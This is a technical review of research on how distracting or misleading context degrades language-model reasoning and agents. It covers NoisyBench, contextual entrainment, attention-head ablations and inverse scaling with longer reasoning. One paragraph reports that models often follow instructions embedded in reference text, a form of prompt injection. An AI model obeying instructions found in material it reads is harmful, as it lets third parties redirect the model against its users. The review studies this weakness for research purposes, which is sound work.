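Hard negatives did the most harm on average, but their effect varied widely between datasets. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84% to 33% on one set of questions about documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics. Gemini had the best clean score in the table but scored lower than gpt-oss-120b with hard negatives. It may have been at a disadvantage because it generated many of the hard negatives.

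Lee, Jo and colleagues also conclude that random text can make models misaligned, but it had a much smaller effect than they suggest on BBQ, the test of social bias they cite as evidence. They report that Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 94% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 93% to 33.7%, but those lower scores are in the hard-negative rows of their results. With random documents the two models scored 90% and 87%, and with random chats 84% and 85%.

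In one experiment, Lee, Jo and colleagues turned the models into agents by giving them tools, such as a document retriever and a calculator, and letting them plan over several steps. The agents did better than the same models without tools in the clean condition, but worse with each of the three kinds of distractor. The researchers suggest that the agents trusted whatever their tools returned, carried mistaken ideas from one step to the next, and ran further searches based on irrelevant text. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not show how much each one contributed.

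### How one score produces an 80% drop

The largest fall in NoisyBench is that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 32.4 to 6.3, a relative drop of 80.6%. This depends heavily on the choice of average. Lee, Jo and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

A score close to zero can dominate a harmonic mean because its reciprocal is very large. With hard negatives, this model scored 0.8% on a set of retail customer-service tasks. That score contributes 1/0.8 = 1.25 to a sum of reciprocals of about 1.74, more than the other ten scores combined. Without the retail tasks in either condition, the harmonic mean falls from 41.5 to 20.3, a drop of 51%. The arithmetic mean of all eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of about 45%.

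The retail score was only 10.2% to begin with. That dataset counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in every one of several attempts, which pushes weak models' scores towards zero. Most of the other datasets count a question as solved if any of several attempts, usually eight, is right, so their scores can stay the same when distractors derail only some attempts.

Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the strongest models of 2025, had no scores close to zero, so the choice of average matters less for it. Its arithmetic mean still falls from 80.2 to 57.0, a relative drop of 29%, compared with 38% for the harmonic mean.

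### Similar distractors, longer reasoning and attention

Lee, Jo and colleagues measured how close each distractor was in meaning to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of thought. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models were probably using the extra words to reason about text that looked relevant.

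They describe this as inverse scaling, meaning that more reasoning leads to worse answers. But the similar distractors could have caused both the longer reasoning and the errors. A model already misled by the distractor may write more, and stopping it earlier wouldn't necessarily help. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the distractor the same.

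Irrelevant text does not always lengthen reasoning. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting averaged 1,631 reasoning tokens with irrelevant context and 2,041 without it, while its average accuracy changed by less than a point.

Adding more hard negatives also made models less certain. As the number rose to ten per question, the probabilities a model gave to possible next tokens became steadily more spread out.

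Lee, Jo and colleagues then looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They used simple arithmetic problems with useless details, such as the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. A small Qwen model gave far more attention to these details when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This suggests that the model was relying on them but doesn't prove it, because a model may also attend to a detail to rule it out. Words can also become more likely in the output just because they appear in the context, an effect called contextual entrainment.

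### Is it distraction or just length?

NoisyBench compares clean problems with longer ones, so the performance drops it measures may partly reflect length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* suggests that this effect can be large. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as inputs grew, even though the five models tested could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell by a similar amount when that information was placed immediately before the question. The proposed remedy is to have the model first repeat the evidence it has found, then solve the problem from that short text.

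Whitespace and masking are both poor controls for length. Masking stops the model from attending to the added tokens, but they still take up positions in the context. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* tested masking on a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens. Masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler readable did not lower it at all. Masking creates a long gap between positions that does not occur in training, so it probably exaggerates the effect of length.

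A better control is ordinary text unrelated to the task. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) pads its control problems with unrelated sentences, for example from old books, to match the length of the problems with distractors. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) keeps the number of records and their approximate length constant, and finds that the content of the distractors still matters.

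*Back to the Question* (2026) makes a similar comparison with images. Adding five random images to a visual question lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average, while adding five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2. By that measure, the added length accounts for about a quarter of the loss, although the share varied between tests.

Agents have a related problem finding information in their own records. According to *AgentLongBench* (2026), they do worse when the answer is in dense tool logs than when it is easier to pick out, even if the context is the same length. Keeping the record short would therefore only partly help.

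### Training models to find what matters

Yang and colleagues tested whether practice with distractors helps. They trained a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, on 30,000 GSM-DC problems with up to 15 steps, and then measured its step accuracy on new problems:

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 13.2% |
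| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 6.9% |
| Moderate number | 69.4% | 65.8% | 7.2% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 18.6% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors when their length was familiar, and did not reduce accuracy on problems without distractors. The gain on longer problems was small. The same model scored 18.6% on longer problems with distractors and 19.9% on those without, so most of its failures came from the number of steps. Training with few or moderate numbers of distractors made the model less accurate on longer problems than training with none did, which is harder to explain.

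The researchers then added a guided search. The model proposes several possible next steps, a second model scores each partial solution, and the search continues from the best ones. For the model trained with many distractors, this raised accuracy on the longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2%, and on the shorter ones from 78.0% to 79.5%. The scoring model was trained on solutions in which a program had marked the first mistake. This marking is easy in GSM-DC because the program has the correct path, but an agent repairing software rarely has such a program to check its steps.

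On NoisyBench, prompts designed to help models use long collections of text made little difference overall, and fine-tuning on worked answers usually made performance worse. Lee, Jo and colleagues also tried three methods that rewrite the prompt or keep notes between problems, two of which store lessons much as the agents in *ExpeL* do. These methods brought little improvement. They depend on models that distractors can mislead, and they sometimes discarded information the task needed.

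Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, worked better. One version rewarded only correct answers. The other, called Rationale-Aware Reward or RARE, gave an additional reward when the model copied or paraphrased the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A judge model compared that passage with a reference prepared in advance. These are the average scores with hard negatives:

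| Model | Before training | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The reward for evidence added about two points in each case. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding answers alone, which Lee, Jo and colleagues describe as insufficient. In their results for random documents, the printed average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B after training with both rewards seems to be a mistake, because the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is about 45. The printed figure makes the benefit appear much larger with random documents.

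They also report that training with RARE improves performance on clean problems, so some of the gain may come from better general ability rather than resistance to distractors. RARE needs a reference that identifies the useful information. This is difficult to provide for an agent's own notes if nobody yet knows which notes are right.

### Newer models and contradictions

The original test of distraction added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems, which no longer hinders many models much. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added such sentences to 100 problems at five levels of severity, and counted a model as collapsing if its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed, at the first level, while OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and even the small Phi-4-mini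 did not collapse at any level. GPT-4o-mini also collapsed in a separate test that padded the problems with inessential material on the same topic.

Average scores have also become steadier in more recent models. *The Illusion of Robustness* found that irrelevant context changed the averages of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by at most 2.1 points, and by at most 0.6 points when the models reasoned before answering. Its main argument is that a steady average can hide individual answers that flip. As with Gain and Regression, we would need a second run without the irrelevant context to see how many answers would have flipped anyway.

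*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested much longer contexts, with questions about networks of real-world data. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% whether the context had 200,000 tokens or 922,000. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that was not statistically significant but could still be real. The type of filler (essays, code or Wikipedia text) made little difference. All of the filler was unrelated to the questions, so these results do not show how well the newer models resist hard negatives.

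Ignoring irrelevant text also seems to be easier than noticing a contradiction. In another test, Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a middle step of a five-rule chain, and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. The seven models tuned to answer directly almost never gave that answer. They usually followed the chain and answered "True", although four of them had stayed at least 95% accurate with up to 128 irrelevant rules. The best of the models trained to reason at length answered "Indeterminate" 72.5% of the time. The models weren't told that a contradiction called for "Indeterminate", so some may have noticed the conflict but interpreted the options differently.

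Golsefid found a similar weakness when problems had an impossible premise and the right response was to point that out. The three larger models scored 7–8% because they usually calculated an answer anyway.

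## Why text that should be ignored still changes the answer

Accuracy scores can show that a distractor hurt performance, but not what happened inside the model. To study that, researchers mostly use short factual completions with one-word answers, where they can measure how added text changes the answer's probability.

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities:

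$$P(w) = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Here ℓ is a token's logit, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7. Raising all the logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Attention heads are the parts of the model that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens and adds information from them to the model's running calculation, which eventually produces the logits.

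### Words that become likelier because they are there

The right way to complete "Greece is located on the continent of" is "Europe". Now put the sentence "Japan is in Asia" in front of it. The sentence is true and has no bearing on Greece, but it makes the model more likely to answer "Asia". Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this effect contextual entrainment. For a context c, a query q and a word w that appears in c, its size is the change in log-probability when the context is added:

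$$\Delta(w) = \ln \frac{P(w \mid c, q)}{P(w \mid q)}$$

In the example, c is the sentence about Japan, q is the unfinished sentence about Greece, and w is "Asia". If the probability of "Asia" rose from 0.1% to 3%, the change would be ln(0.03/0.001), or about 3.4. These probabilities are invented. When Niu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the continents of landmarks, adding a sentence about another landmark raised the average probability of the wrong continent from 0.9% to 7% and lowered that of the right one from 36% to 28%.

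They tested five models on facts of 15 kinds, such as capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit, with four types of context. For the question about Greece, these could be:

- Related: "Japan is in Asia."
- Irrelevant: "Bananas are yellow."
- Random: the single word "Promotion".
- Counterfactual: "Japan is in Africa."

The distracting word became more likely in every model. Its probability was usually tiny to begin with, between 0.001% and 0.1%, and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

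| Context | Distracting word, before and after | Right answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The random words are the best evidence that a word's presence is enough to make the model more likely to answer with it, because "Promotion" isn't a plausible continent. Meaning still affects the size of the effect. Although neither sentence about Japan was relevant to Greece, the false one made "Africa" more likely by a larger amount than the true one did for "Asia".

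However, entrainment of the distracting word explains little of the drop in the right answer's probability in this table. After an irrelevant sentence, that probability fell by about 3 percentage points, while the distracting word's probability rose by only a quarter of a point. Most of the lost probability must have gone to other words.

### Copying with and without a cue

Researchers already knew of attention heads that copy from the context, such as induction heads. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, induction heads make B more likely. Niu and colleagues give the example of a meaningless string, "Category 40 ids node struction". When "Category 40 ids node" appears again, the model predicts "struction". This copying helps models repeat names and follow patterns set by examples.

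Contextual entrainment makes a word more likely once it has appeared in the prompt, even if the words before it aren't repeated. For example, if "Promotion" appeared earlier, it becomes more likely after "Greece is located on the continent of", even though nothing in that phrase appeared earlier. Entrainment can also occur alongside induction, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where the repeated wording gives induction heads a cue to copy "Tokyo".

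Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured how much attention heads that copy words from the context still do so without a repeated word as a cue. They changed the word before the copied one so that the later text no longer repeated it. The heads kept 7–26% of their direct contribution to the copied word, depending on the model, while separately chosen induction heads kept at most 4%. Some copying therefore seems to happen without the cue, but the same heads copied much more with it.

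### From single words to sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to whole sentences and tested 26 models from seven families. In one example, the context is "Paris is part of France" and the question asks which country Tokyo is in. They calculate how much more likely the model becomes to repeat the sentence about Paris, averaged over its tokens:

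$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|} \ln \frac{P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i})}{P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})}$$

The sentence has |c| tokens, and $c_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token i. The average across six versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral was 2.02, so each token became about 7.5 times as likely. At that rate, a six-token sentence becomes about 180,000 times as likely, though its initial probability is very low.

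This formula doesn't separate entrainment from induction. To score the word "France", it repeats "Paris is part of", and induction heads respond to that kind of repeated beginning. Only the first token of the sentence is scored without that cue.

Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely. Accuracy fell from 74% without context to 56% after a true sentence about something else, and to 47% after a false one about the question's subject, such as "Tokyo is part of France". Models tuned to follow instructions usually lost less accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the true sentence lowered accuracy from 79% to 45% before this tuning, but only from 79% to 73% after it.

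Copying can't be the only reason for these losses. The tuned version of Gemma-2-9B fell from 81% to 53% when the context was its own earlier answer, which was usually right. The extra sentence may have changed the form of the reply, and Liu and Chu scored replies by looking for the expected text, so they could have marked some correct replies wrong.

### Larger models copy less of some things

Liu and Chu gave models an opinion about one topic from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and asked about another. In most of their comparisons, sentence-level entrainment, the tendency to repeat the opinion, was weaker in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 3.91, making each token about 50 times as likely. The model with 32 billion scored 3.35, which still made each token about 29 times as likely.

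Meanwhile, the context had more effect on sentences outside it as models got larger. In the same family, the boost to an opinion supporting the item in the question rose from 0.06 to 0.27. Opposing opinions also gained more in larger models. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up more of the context's topic and style. Style is a likely cause, since GPT-5.4 wrote all the supporting and opposing opinions.

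False factual sentences were an exception, with entrainment rising slightly as models grew. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for single words in *Better and Worse with Scale*. They compared models from the older Cerebras-GPT family, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. After a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the boost to the false word's logit fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. After a random word, the boost to that word's logit rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

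The larger models may have resisted "Munich" because they knew Germany's capital better, whereas a random word contradicts nothing they know. Liu and Chu's measure also counts repeating the entire false sentence, not only choosing the false word. These results therefore don't establish that entrainment disappears as models get larger.

### Switching heads off

NoisyBench shows only a correlation between attention and wrong answers. Attention maps can suggest hypotheses, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains, but testing those hypotheses requires changing the model.

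Niu and colleagues tested whether particular attention heads cause the distraction by setting their output to zero. They gave each head in Llama-3.1-8B an on/off switch and trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the right answer and the distracting word, with a penalty for every head switched off. Depending on the type of fact, this switched off 30 to 110 heads, or roughly 3–10%. They then checked the result on facts not used in training.

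For capital cities, it chose 36 heads. The average gap was 10.76 without a distracting sentence and 7.69 with one. Turning those heads off with the distracting sentence still there raised the gap to 13.20, which more than undid the distraction. The right capital had the highest probability on average even before the intervention, so in this case the heads affected the size of the gap more than the answer.

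In one example, the context "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" came before a question about Nigeria's capital. Moscow and Berlin were among the model's top four answers, and both fell below 50th place when the heads were turned off. Berlin doesn't appear in the prompt, so the heads seem to promote associated words as well as words that appear in it.

Experiments that remove one attention head are easy to get wrong. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) shows that a natural way of programming them removes a mixture of many heads' outputs instead. On a copying task, the faulty and correct methods shared none of their top five heads. Huang also recommends comparing results with those for randomly chosen heads and testing on new data.

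Niu and colleagues concluded that each type of fact has its own entrainment heads, because the search for each type returned a different set. But five repeated searches for capital cities also returned different sets, and any two shared only 32–55% of their combined heads. So some of the variation between types of fact could come from the search itself.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found more evidence of a common core. They searched for 80 heads using a mixture of 19 types of fact, and compared them with the 80 found for each type alone. The mixed set shared about 33 heads with the average single-type set, compared with about six expected by chance. It was also slightly better at reducing distraction, whereas random sets of heads had almost no benefit or did harm.

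Liu and Chu found shared heads too, amounting to 2–4% of each model's total. Their results also allow a rough check of how much of the lost accuracy comes from entrainment. These are averages over six models, where the context is a true sentence about something else:

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% | 16.8 |
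| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% | 14.6 |
| Heads shared by many types of fact | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% | 10.7 |
| Heads found for each type of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% | 8.6 |

About half of the loss remains in the last row, where the entrainment heads are switched off, which suggests that entrainment explains only part of the problem. The comparison is imperfect because switching off those heads also made the models perform worse without any context.

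### Why the right answer loses support

In an example from *The Intrusion Pathway*, by Kukreja and colleagues, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. A boost to "Computers" can reduce the probability of "Berlin", but it doesn't explain why the logit of "Berlin" itself falls, so the paper looks for another cause.

A drop in the right answer's logit isn't always harmful, because the logits of competing words may drop too. In Llama-3.1-8B, short irrelevant facts lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28. Irrelevant passages of about 100 tokens reduced the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short facts slightly increased the lead.

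Kukreja and colleagues then searched for what they call intrusion heads, which attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer than before. The information these heads took from the irrelevant text promoted distracting words but did almost nothing to reduce the model's support for the right answer. That support fell because the heads passed on less information from the question.

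Some of this weakening may come from adding any text at all. When the researchers used neutral filler of the same length as the baseline, much of the measured loss of support for the right answer disappeared, but the boost to distracting words remained. This fits the earlier evidence that length and content can each do damage.

None of the top twenty intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B were among the 36 that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. The two searches produced different groups of heads, but this is not strong evidence for two separate mechanisms, because a random set of twenty heads would also miss all 36 about half the time.

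In the most useful result for longer tasks, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten intrusion heads, 1% of the total, from attending to the context. They chose the heads using short factual completions, then tested the block on GSM-IC, GSM-DC and two sets of questions about documents, where it recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Recovery on one of the document sets was 63% in the main results but 45% in an appendix that compares the methods on the same settings.

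Blocking the heads also helped when models wrote out their reasoning. On GSM-IC, distractors lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and blocking the heads raised it to 51%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 64% to 47%, then rose to 59% with the heads blocked. So heads identified using one-word completions can affect a short chain of reasoning, at least in small models without instruction tuning.

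### What suppressing context would cost

Related context can help even when it doesn't contain the answer. Llama-3.1-8B favoured words such as "love" and "football" when asked to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of". When a sentence about the main language of Russia was placed before the same prompt, it favoured "Spanish". The added sentence made "Russian" more likely, but it also showed that the answer should be the name of a language.

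Unrelated text sometimes improved the answer too. For questions about national languages, a related sentence raised the average probability of the right answer from 23% to 56%, and so did a factual sentence on an unrelated subject. A random word lowered it. Perhaps any complete factual sentence was enough to suggest that a fact should follow. For questions about currencies, only the related sentence helped, raising the probability from 19% to 51%.

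Switching off heads can remove such benefits along with the distraction. Niu and colleagues report that switching off the 36 capital-city heads had small side effects, including a fall from 56.3% to 55.5% on ten subjects of the MMLU exam. But the model's first choice was the right country for only 54.5% of landmarks, down from 72%. They consider first-choice accuracy unreliable because some questions have several good answers, such as the colour of an apple. This objection is weaker for landmarks because most are in only one country.

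Blocking the intrusion heads did little harm when all the context was useful. But when a useful sentence and an irrelevant one appeared together, blocking the heads from both made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. The method doesn't identify irrelevant text, so someone would have to mark it in advance, and doing that reliably is much of the problem for an agent working from its own notes.

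### From one-word answers to agent runs

Switching off attention heads gives causal evidence about short factual completions and, for intrusion heads, some evidence about school arithmetic and questions about documents. None of these experiments shows that the same heads cause errors in long agent tasks. The models tested had at most about nine billion parameters, and none had to choose actions, read the results and recover from mistakes.

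Contextual entrainment also makes less definite predictions for agents. In the lamp task, a false note says that the lamp is on desk 2. The description of the room already mentions both desks, so both names should already be more likely to appear in the agent's output. The note mentions desk 2 once more and links it to the lamp. An agent that goes there may have understood the note and believed it, which is a different failure from simply copying a word and needs a different remedy.

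An agent also constantly has to copy the exact names of desks, files or customers from its context to write valid actions, so suppressing copying in general could prevent it from acting on correct information.

The order of events also matters in stored experience. Zhao, Wang and colleagues give their agents shuffled runs that contain the same steps as the originals. If an agent behaves differently with the shuffled version, the presence of certain words alone can't explain the change.

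A direct test would give an agent the false note about the lamp and switch off the suspected heads during the run. For comparison, it would also need runs with random heads switched off and runs with a correct note. If the heads matter as these studies suggest, switching them off should make the agent go to desk 2 less often after the false note, and it should still go straight to desk 1 after the correct one.

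## What written reasoning does with misleading information

There are good reasons to expect that writing out the steps could either help or hurt a model dealing with misleading information. A model that works in steps can check each fact against the question and leave out what it doesn't need. Consistent with this, *The Illusion of Robustness* found that irrelevant context changed the average scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 less when the models reasoned before answering. But a mistaken thought stays in the context and can shape later steps, as when the agent in *Reflexion* tried to use a lamp that wasn't there.

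### Counting two pieces of fruit

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes answers worse. They tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. A typical question tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, and then asks how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. The distractors are either mathematical statements, for instance about probabilities, or snippets of Python code.

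They varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In one setup they imposed it, by turning the reasoning off or by telling the model to "think", "think harder" or "ultrathink" within a given number of tokens. (OpenAI's models have low, medium and high settings instead.) In the other setup each model chose its own length. Gema and colleagues collected five answers to every question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. With the mathematical distractors, accuracy changed as follows from the least reasoning to the most:

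| Model | Imposed length | Length chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Near 100% → about 85–90% | A similar fall |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No such fall | 70% → 30% with five distractors |
| OpenAI o3 | Stable | A weak decline |

Part of o3's stability may come from its shorter reasoning on these questions. The results differed with Python code. When reasoning lengths were imposed, Opus 4 fell to about 80%, R1 barely changed, and o3 improved as it reasoned more, though it started lower.

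In their written reasoning, models often took up a distractor, considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractor and got the question wrong. They also tried to use every fact in the prompt, which is sensible for most questions because people usually mention a number for a reason.

Another set of questions imitates famous puzzles. One states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. When the reasoning length was imposed, adding distractors tended to make the models more accurate, especially o3, probably because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

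The harm doesn't appear on every task. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM-IC, the arithmetic problems with one irrelevant sentence each, stayed high however long the models reasoned.

One of their tasks tests how a model weighs evidence more than whether it can ignore it. The model predicts a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time has a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, far higher than any other factor. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Showing it 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely corrected this. The record of real outcomes seems to have kept the model from adopting a plausible but less accurate theory, as stored experience is supposed to do for an agent.

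### Do long answers cause mistakes, or mistakes cause long answers?

Ranking a model's answers by length can't establish that length causes errors. Suppose a model gets confused in 30% of its attempts, at random, and that confused attempts always run longer than the others and always end in a wrong answer. If it answers a question five times, the shortest answer is wrong only if all five attempts were confused, and the longest is right only if none was:

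$$P(\text{shortest right}) = 1 - 0.3^5 \approx 99.8\%, \qquad P(\text{longest right}) = 0.7^5 \approx 16.8\%$$

In this example, accuracy appears to collapse as reasoning gets longer, even though the extra length did no harm. Lee, Jo and colleagues used this ranking in NoisyBench and found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every dataset once hard negatives were present, but the length may not have caused the drop there either.

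Hard questions can lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by collecting 16 answers per question from ten models and comparing each answer only with others to the same question. For most models, the shorter answers were still more accurate. The difficulty of the question can't explain this result, but confusion in a particular attempt still could.

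There is some direct evidence for confusion. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro mark the first invalid step in a small model's solutions to competition problems, with people checking its work. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the solution, and most of the extra length came after the error. But the 85% is partly a result of that length. A mistake at step 10 is halfway through a 20-step solution but only a tenth of the way through a 100-step one, so a model that writes a lot after its mistakes will seem to make them early. *Re²* (2026) used 128 answers per problem and also found that the long ones typically followed an early mistake.

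A long answer is a stronger sign of error in some models than in others. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 solved 93% of problems at its most accurate answer lengths but 44% in the longest tenth of its answers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved 84% in its longest tenth, a few points below its peak. This comparison mixes easy and hard problems, so difficulty may explain part of R1's drop.

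Comparing longer and shorter answers can also make longer reasoning look helpful when it reduces accuracy. In one condition of *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), answers with more steps were more often right, but randomly assigning models to reason for longer made them less accurate. Only the random assignment supports a conclusion about cause, because it happens before the model writes anything.

This is why the imposed lengths matter more than the ranked answers. A reader of the forum post about *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* objected that a confused model may write more under any budget, so confusion could cause both the length and the errors. But Gema and colleagues average all the answers under each budget before comparing budgets, so a confused answer stays in its own group however long it gets and can't create a difference between groups. Opus 4's drop in accuracy under imposed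 lengths is therefore decent evidence that asking for more reasoning did harm.

It is less clear whether the length of the reasoning itself caused the fall. A request to "ultrathink" also suggests that the question is hard, which could lead a model to look for a way to use the probabilities. R1's much larger fall appeared only when the model chose how long to reason, and it may mostly reflect confusion.

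### Tests on newer models

Opus 4, o3 and R1 date from 2025, and stronger models have replaced them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026, along with the much older GPT-4o, on school arithmetic problems with an irrelevant clause added. In the 2024 study it revisits, such clauses cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. For the 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses, and the models again did much worse with them.

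GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and passed only 117 of the 945. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", and a careful reader might well include that in the calculation. With the 117 remaining clauses, the models lost only 0–2 points. Much of the original drop may therefore come from the models' reasonable guesses about what the question meant.

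The check probably exaggerates how much the problem has shrunk. It keeps clauses that a strong model can easily dismiss, so it may also discard distractors that are irrelevant but tempting. Opus also checked the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, although neither set produced a drop distinguishable from zero. With only 117 questions, a real loss of a few points could go unnoticed. The test also didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so it can't show whether Opus 4.6 would still miscount two pieces of fruit after reasoning at length.

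Written reasoning doesn't reliably help models ignore another kind of distractor, an instruction in a reference text that they should treat only as text. In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), larger Qwen3 models without written reasoning followed such instructions more often than smaller ones. The average pass rate fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. Written reasoning helped only some models, and the paper suggests that the others lacked the capacity to filter their own intermediate steps.

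### Deleting a wrong turn

If wrong ideas in the reasoning do damage, deleting them should help. Feng and colleagues tried this on 80 wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b. Claude 3.7 Sonnet located the failed branches, which are lines of attack that the model tried and abandoned. The researchers cut each solution off at the end of a failed branch, and then either kept the branch, replaced it with a short summary or removed it. The original model continued from each version eight times. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

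| Model and branch | Branch kept | Summary only | Branch removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing text gives the model no new information, so the gains of 8–14 points are good evidence that the failed branch was hurting its performance. Feng and colleagues conclude that models don't fully "unsee" their mistakes after backtracking. But the version that keeps the failed branch stops where the branch ends, so some continuations may have continued it. The researchers also edited only solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, whose failed branches were probably more harmful than usual.

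The middle column is encouraging for agents that store lessons, because a short summary of a failed attempt did much less harm than the full attempt in three of the four comparisons. The exception is the first branch in gpt-oss-120b's solutions, where replacing the full attempt with a summary recovered less than two of the eight points lost.

A wrong step doesn't always affect the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) placed an error at an early, middle or late point in models' reasoning. With early errors, the models carried the error into the answer 33.5% of the time, corrected it 29.3% of the time, and otherwise did neither. With late errors, they did neither 53.9% of the time and carried the error into the answer only 22.5% of the time. However, this pattern by position did not hold when a similar number of steps remained, and the kind of task mattered more. With late errors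 that had three or four steps left, models carried the error into the answer 38.1% of the time on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 4.8% of the time on school arithmetic.

A mistake in a model's written reasoning may not have affected its answer, especially on easy problems the model can solve without relying on that reasoning.

### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

A model might notice a bad thought if asked about it and still follow it when solving a problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, measured the two abilities separately. They used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and four kinds of thought. One question asks for p(8), where p is a polynomial of degree five and p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for n from 2 to 7. The thoughts for this question were:

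- Uninformative: general rambling about working step by step, with nothing specific to the problem.
- Irrelevant: a solution to another question, which is about photosynthesis.
- Misdirecting: a solution to a slightly different problem, which asks for p(6) and has a polynomial of degree three.
- Incorrect: an attempt at the right problem that arrives at 1/9, when the answer is 3/56.

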